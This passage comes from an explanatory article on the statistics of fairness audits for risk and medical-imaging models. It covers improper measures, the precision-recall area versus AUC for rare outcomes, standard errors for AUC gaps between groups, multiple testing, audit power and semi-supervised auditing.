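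The guidance also warns against *improper* measures, which can reward wrong probabilities over correct ones. Accuracy is improper at most thresholds. Suppose everyone in a group has a 30% risk and doctors treat anyone whose score is 25% or higher. If the score is correct, they treat everybody, which is "accurate" for only 30% of the group, but if it is wrongly set at 20%, they treat nobody, which is accurate for 70%. The fairness score in the Georgia contest had the same defect, because it gave entrants a reason to replace their best estimates with 0.4999.

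## Rare outcomes and small groups

Among the women released in 2019, PATTERN had its highest AUC, 0.860, for Asian women. That estimate is very uncertain because only about 16 of the 96 Asian women in the data reoffended. When outcomes are rare, many researchers replace AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve, which can favour groups with higher base rates.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

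The precision-recall curve plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (the true positive rate) as the threshold moves. A common estimate of the area under it is *average precision*, the mean of the precision values obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. In the 200-person example, the 80 positives with a score of 0.8 each contribute a precision of 0.8, and the 20 with a score of 0.2 each contribute 0.5. The estimated area is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

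A useless score has an expected precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so the chance level for the precision-recall area is the base rate, not 0.5. This makes comparisons between groups misleading. In the example, the within-group AUC is 0.747 in both groups, but the precision-recall area is 0.61 in group A and 0.79 in group B. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance between patient groups, warn that such areas are not meaningfully comparable when base rates differ. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, nevertheless measures unfairness by the largest difference in this area between groups. By that measure, a model could look unfair simply because a disease is more common in one group.

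Flach and colleagues proposed a rescaled version of the precision-recall curve, the precision-recall-gain curve, to remove the dependence on the base rate. Sutariya and Petersen found that the area under it is often undefined for small groups with rare outcomes. The area starts at the point where recall equals the base rate, and the curve may have no such point. In group A, for example, the base rate is 35%, but the people with the highest score already include 57% of the positives, so no threshold gives a recall of 35%.

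Some researchers make the opposite mistake and correct AUC for differences in base rate, which do not affect it. *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect cancer in scans, reweights positives and negatives so that both contribute equally, because tumours are more common in some groups than in others. But giving all positives one weight and all negatives another does not change the ROC curve. *BenchX* also reports much lower F1 scores for patients aged 40 or under. F1 does depend on the base rate, because it includes precision, so part of that gap could reflect rarer tumours in this age group.

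### Why mistakes near the top count for more

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, challenge the widespread belief that the precision-recall area is better than AUC for rare outcomes. They start by writing both areas in terms of false positives. Let FPR(*t*) be the false positive rate at threshold *t*, and F(*t*) the share of all people who score that high. If no two people have the same score, then

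AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*),

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(*t*) / F(*t*)],

where π is the base rate and both averages run over the scores of the positives. The second formula follows from the definition of precision. One minus the precision is the share of flagged people who are negatives, which equals (1 − π) × FPR(*t*) / F(*t*).

AUC therefore gives every false positive the same weight. The precision-recall area divides by F(*t*), so a false positive counts more at scores so high that the model rarely gives them.

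An invented ranking of ten people shows the effect. From highest score to lowest, it runs N P P N N N N N P N, where P is a positive and N a negative. The top four people belong to group E, with a base rate of 50%, and the other six to group F, with a base rate of 17%. A developer can correct one mistake by swapping two neighbours.

| Correction | Pooled AUC | Precision-recall area | AUC within E | AUC within F |
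|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Swap first and second | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Swap eighth and ninth | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The two corrections raise AUC by the same amount, but the one in group E raises the precision-recall area twelve times as much as the one in group F, even though the tool already ranks members of group E more accurately.

McDermott and colleagues prove that, for any ranking without ties, swapping a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours always raises AUC by the same amount, but raises the precision-recall area more the higher the pair's scores are. They also prove that if the score is calibrated for one of two groups and that group's base rate falls towards zero, the correction that most raises the precision-recall area lies entirely within the other group with probability approaching 1. This happens because a calibrated score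 gives high values to hardly anyone in a group with hardly any positives, so the mistakes near the top of the ranking involve people in the other group.

This last result holds in the limit as the outcome becomes rarer, so it does not establish how rare the outcome has to be. It also requires perfect calibration for the rarer group, which the researchers call one of its largest limitations.

### Does it happen in practice?

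McDermott and colleagues first simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly made whichever correction most improved the chosen measure, either AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve, for 50 steps. In a more realistic version, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways, kept the best result and repeated this 25 times. Both groups improved together when the measure was AUC. When it was the precision-recall area, the 5% group improved more, and in the shuffling version the 1% group's AUC fell.

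The first version of the simulation had 200 people per group and the second had 100, so the group with the rarer outcome had only about two positives in the first and one in the second. The researchers repeated each version on 20 random data sets, which makes the average direction of the effect believable, but its size may not carry over to larger groups.

They then trained many XGBoost models on four real data sets: Adult, COMPAS, law school records and hospital records. In eight comparisons, by sex and by race in each data set, they checked whether models with a high precision-recall area tended to favour the group with the higher base rate more than models with a high AUC did. The results were mixed where base rates were similar, but the precision-recall area did favour the group with the higher base rate where they differed more. The effect was mild and grew with the difference in base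 rates (a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons). All the differences in base rates were much smaller than the fivefold difference in the simulations.

Selecting models by pooled AUC can also favor the group with the higher base rate. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 5% and 1%, about 41% of all positive-negative pairs lie within the first group and only 9% within the second. Correcting any misranked pair raises the AUC by the same amount, but the first group has more pairs to correct. A developer who cares about the group with the rarer outcome has to look at its results separately, whichever area under the curve they use to choose the model.

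McDermott and colleagues still recommend the precision-recall area for some tasks, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives are the most expensive errors and no groups of people compete. They recommend AUC for cancer screening, because a missed case usually has a low score and the precision-recall area gives little weight to mistakes among low scores. This advice seems sound for choosing among models before anyone knows the threshold.

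The belief they criticise is common. They found 424 papers that assert it, of which 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only sources that do not make the claim. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) still chooses which version of its model to test by the highest precision-recall area, on the grounds that many abnormalities are rare. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, think AUC gives too little information about clinical usefulness when an outcome is rare. They also examine precision, recall, calibration and decision curves, rather than replacing AUC with another summary area.

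### How uncertain an AUC is

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives the usual formula for the standard error of an AUC. Write θ for the AUC, *n*₁ for the number of positives and *n*₀ for the number of negatives. Then

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − θ²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − θ²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }.

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations *Q*₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q*₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which assume exponentially distributed scores. They found that other distributions give similar standard errors.

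For an AUC of 0.75, *Q*₁ is 0.600, *Q*₂ is 0.643 and θ² is 0.5625. With 20 positives and 80 negatives, the numerator is 0.19 + 0.71 + 6.35 = 7.25. Dividing by 1,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.067, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.88. With 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.007 and the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.76.

The formula in Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' paper gives a different answer because it has the number of positives in both brackets. For the smaller sample it gives 0.039 instead of 0.067, which would make the AUC look much more certain than it is.

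The correct formula also shows why the standard error depends more on the number of positives than on the total number of people. For large samples, the squared standard error is roughly (*Q*₂ − θ²)/*n*₁ + (*Q*₁ − θ²)/*n*₀. The first term shrinks only when the number of positives grows. If an agency with 20 positives and 80 negatives added a million more negatives, the standard error would fall only from 0.067 to 0.063.

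### Testing a gap between two groups

Two groups contain different people, so their AUCs are independent and the standard error of the gap is √(SE*A*² + SE*B*²). Dividing the gap by this standard error gives a *z* value, which is significant at the 5% level if it is beyond ±1.96. Comparing two tools on the same people requires another method because the two AUCs are correlated.

Suppose an agency measures an AUC of 0.75 in one group and 0.78 in another, a gap as large as the one in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool.

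| Positives and negatives in each group | 95% interval for the gap of 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| 200 and 800 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| 2,000 and 8,000 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

With 100 people per group, we can learn almost nothing from the data about which group has the higher AUC. With 10,000 per group, there is clearly a gap, though it could be as small as 0.01.

Hanley and McNeil also calculated that a study needs 565 positives and 565 negatives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80 with a one-sided test. For AUCs of 0.75 and 0.78, the same formula gives about 1,590 of each. An auditor who does not know in advance which group will have the lower AUC should use a two-sided test, which raises that number to about 2,020.

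PATTERN's AUC was 0.085 higher for Asian women than for white women, but the standard error of that gap is about 0.062, so chance could easily explain it. The gap between white and Black men was smaller, at 0.046, but chance is unlikely to explain it because each group had thousands of positives and the standard error is about 0.006.

Statistical software often uses a method by DeLong and colleagues instead. It is the default in Stata's *roctab*, with Hanley and McNeil's formula as an option. DeLong's method calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The more these shares vary from person to person, the larger the standard error. In the 200-person example, the standard error is 0.046 for each group's AUC and 0.064 for the gap between groups A and B. If those 200 people were a sample from a larger population, the groups'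 identical AUCs would be compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.13 in either direction.

An agency that wants to claim equal AUCs should name the largest gap it would tolerate and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

DeLong's method fails when every positive outscores every negative. All the shares are then 1, so the standard error is zero, even with only four people in each group, as in the eight-person example. Sutariya and Petersen use a method by Newcombe for such cases and for groups of 50 or fewer.

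In their own chest X-ray audit, the model's false positive rate for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not. Their plot for Black and white patients shows similar ROC curves, with the same threshold falling at different points on each. This resembles the COMPAS dispute. However, the test set had only about 35 positives per racial group for that label, so the comparison could have missed a large difference in AUC. If the AUCs were around 0.80, one group's would have had to differ from the others' by roughly 0.13 to be significant at the 1% level they used.

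### Many groups at once

Auditors usually compare more than two groups. If a tool treats everyone alike and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Sutariya and Petersen apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. They also limit the number of tests by comparing each group only with its opposite. Women under 25, for instance, are compared with men aged 25 or over, so that test leaves out young men and older women.

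Chance also tends to widen the reported gap between the best and worst groups, much as it inflates ABROCA. Suppose five groups have the same true AUC of 0.75, with 20 positives and 80 negatives each. The expected gap between the highest and lowest estimated AUCs is then about 0.16. With 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives each, the expected gap is still nearly 0.02.

### Counting positives before testing

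*KAISEN* includes the number of positives in its audit. It simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as race and insurance. It tested equalized odds, using the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and reported AUC gaps without testing them.

True positive rates depend only on positives, so the developers counted the positives in each characteristic's smallest category. From that count they estimated the smallest gap the audit had an 80% chance of detecting:

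2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of positives and 0.3 is an assumed rate.

| Characteristic | Positives in smallest category | Average gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9 | 0.274 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 112 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 0.185 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
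| Sex | 149 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The audit found no significant difference between age groups, but it could reliably detect only a gap of 0.33 or more, so this result does not show that the model treats all ages alike. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest category averaged three positives, and the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable gap of 1.02, which is larger than any possible gap.

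Across the 15 characteristics, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of diseases in which it was significant. Dividing each gap by its smallest detectable value raised the correlation to 0.78. But the formula for that value is rough. The disability gap was significant for every disease although its average was well below the supposed minimum, partly because the formula treats both groups as if they were as small as the smaller one. The formula is more useful as a warning beside each result than as a rule for deciding which results to believe.

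### Borrowing strength from people without outcomes

Sometimes an auditor has scores for many people but knows the outcome for only a few, because outcomes can take time to determine. For example, a doctor may need ten minutes to read a discharge summary and decide whether the patient had depression. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) also use the patients without a known outcome. Within each group, they fit a model that estimates the outcome from the score and facts such as age and insurance. They then apply the model to these patients and calculate the group's error rates from the estimates.

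They tested this on a model that detects depression in hospital records, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. The method's estimates of the gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients had at least 43.5% less variance than estimates from the labelled patients alone, which makes the confidence intervals about a quarter narrower. Neither gap was statistically significant with either method.

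Filling in missing outcomes can also make estimates look more certain than they are. In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, an older method that assumes a particular shape for the relation between score and outcome produced 95% intervals that contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled people instead of 400, coverage fell below 40% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Their own method avoids that assumption, but its intervals also became less reliable when the smallest group had only about 40 labelled people.

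The method requires the labelled people to be a random sample, so a court that knows about new arrests only among the people it released could not use it without changes. The method covers seven measures, including error rates, precision and the Brier score, but not AUC.

### Studies that still rely on the AUC gap

The gap between groups' AUCs remains a common measure of fairness in medical imaging. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses the difference in AUC between the best and worst subgroups as its first fairness measure, with subgroups defined by pairs of characteristics such as age and sex. More of that difference comes from chance when a study compares more subgroups or when each subgroup has fewer positives.

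Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the AUC gap to compare conventional models with simulated quantum ones on skin lesions and chest X-rays. They point out that the gap can shrink because the worst group improves or because the best group gets worse, and only the first helps patients, so they accept a smaller gap only if the model's overall performance stays within a margin set in advance. Several of the models with the smallest gaps failed this test, including a quantum network trained to ignore skin type.

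Franco and colleagues' tables give the spread of results over five runs with different random splits of the data. As they acknowledge, these spreads are not confidence intervals, so when the ranges overlap, they cannot establish that one model is fairer than another.
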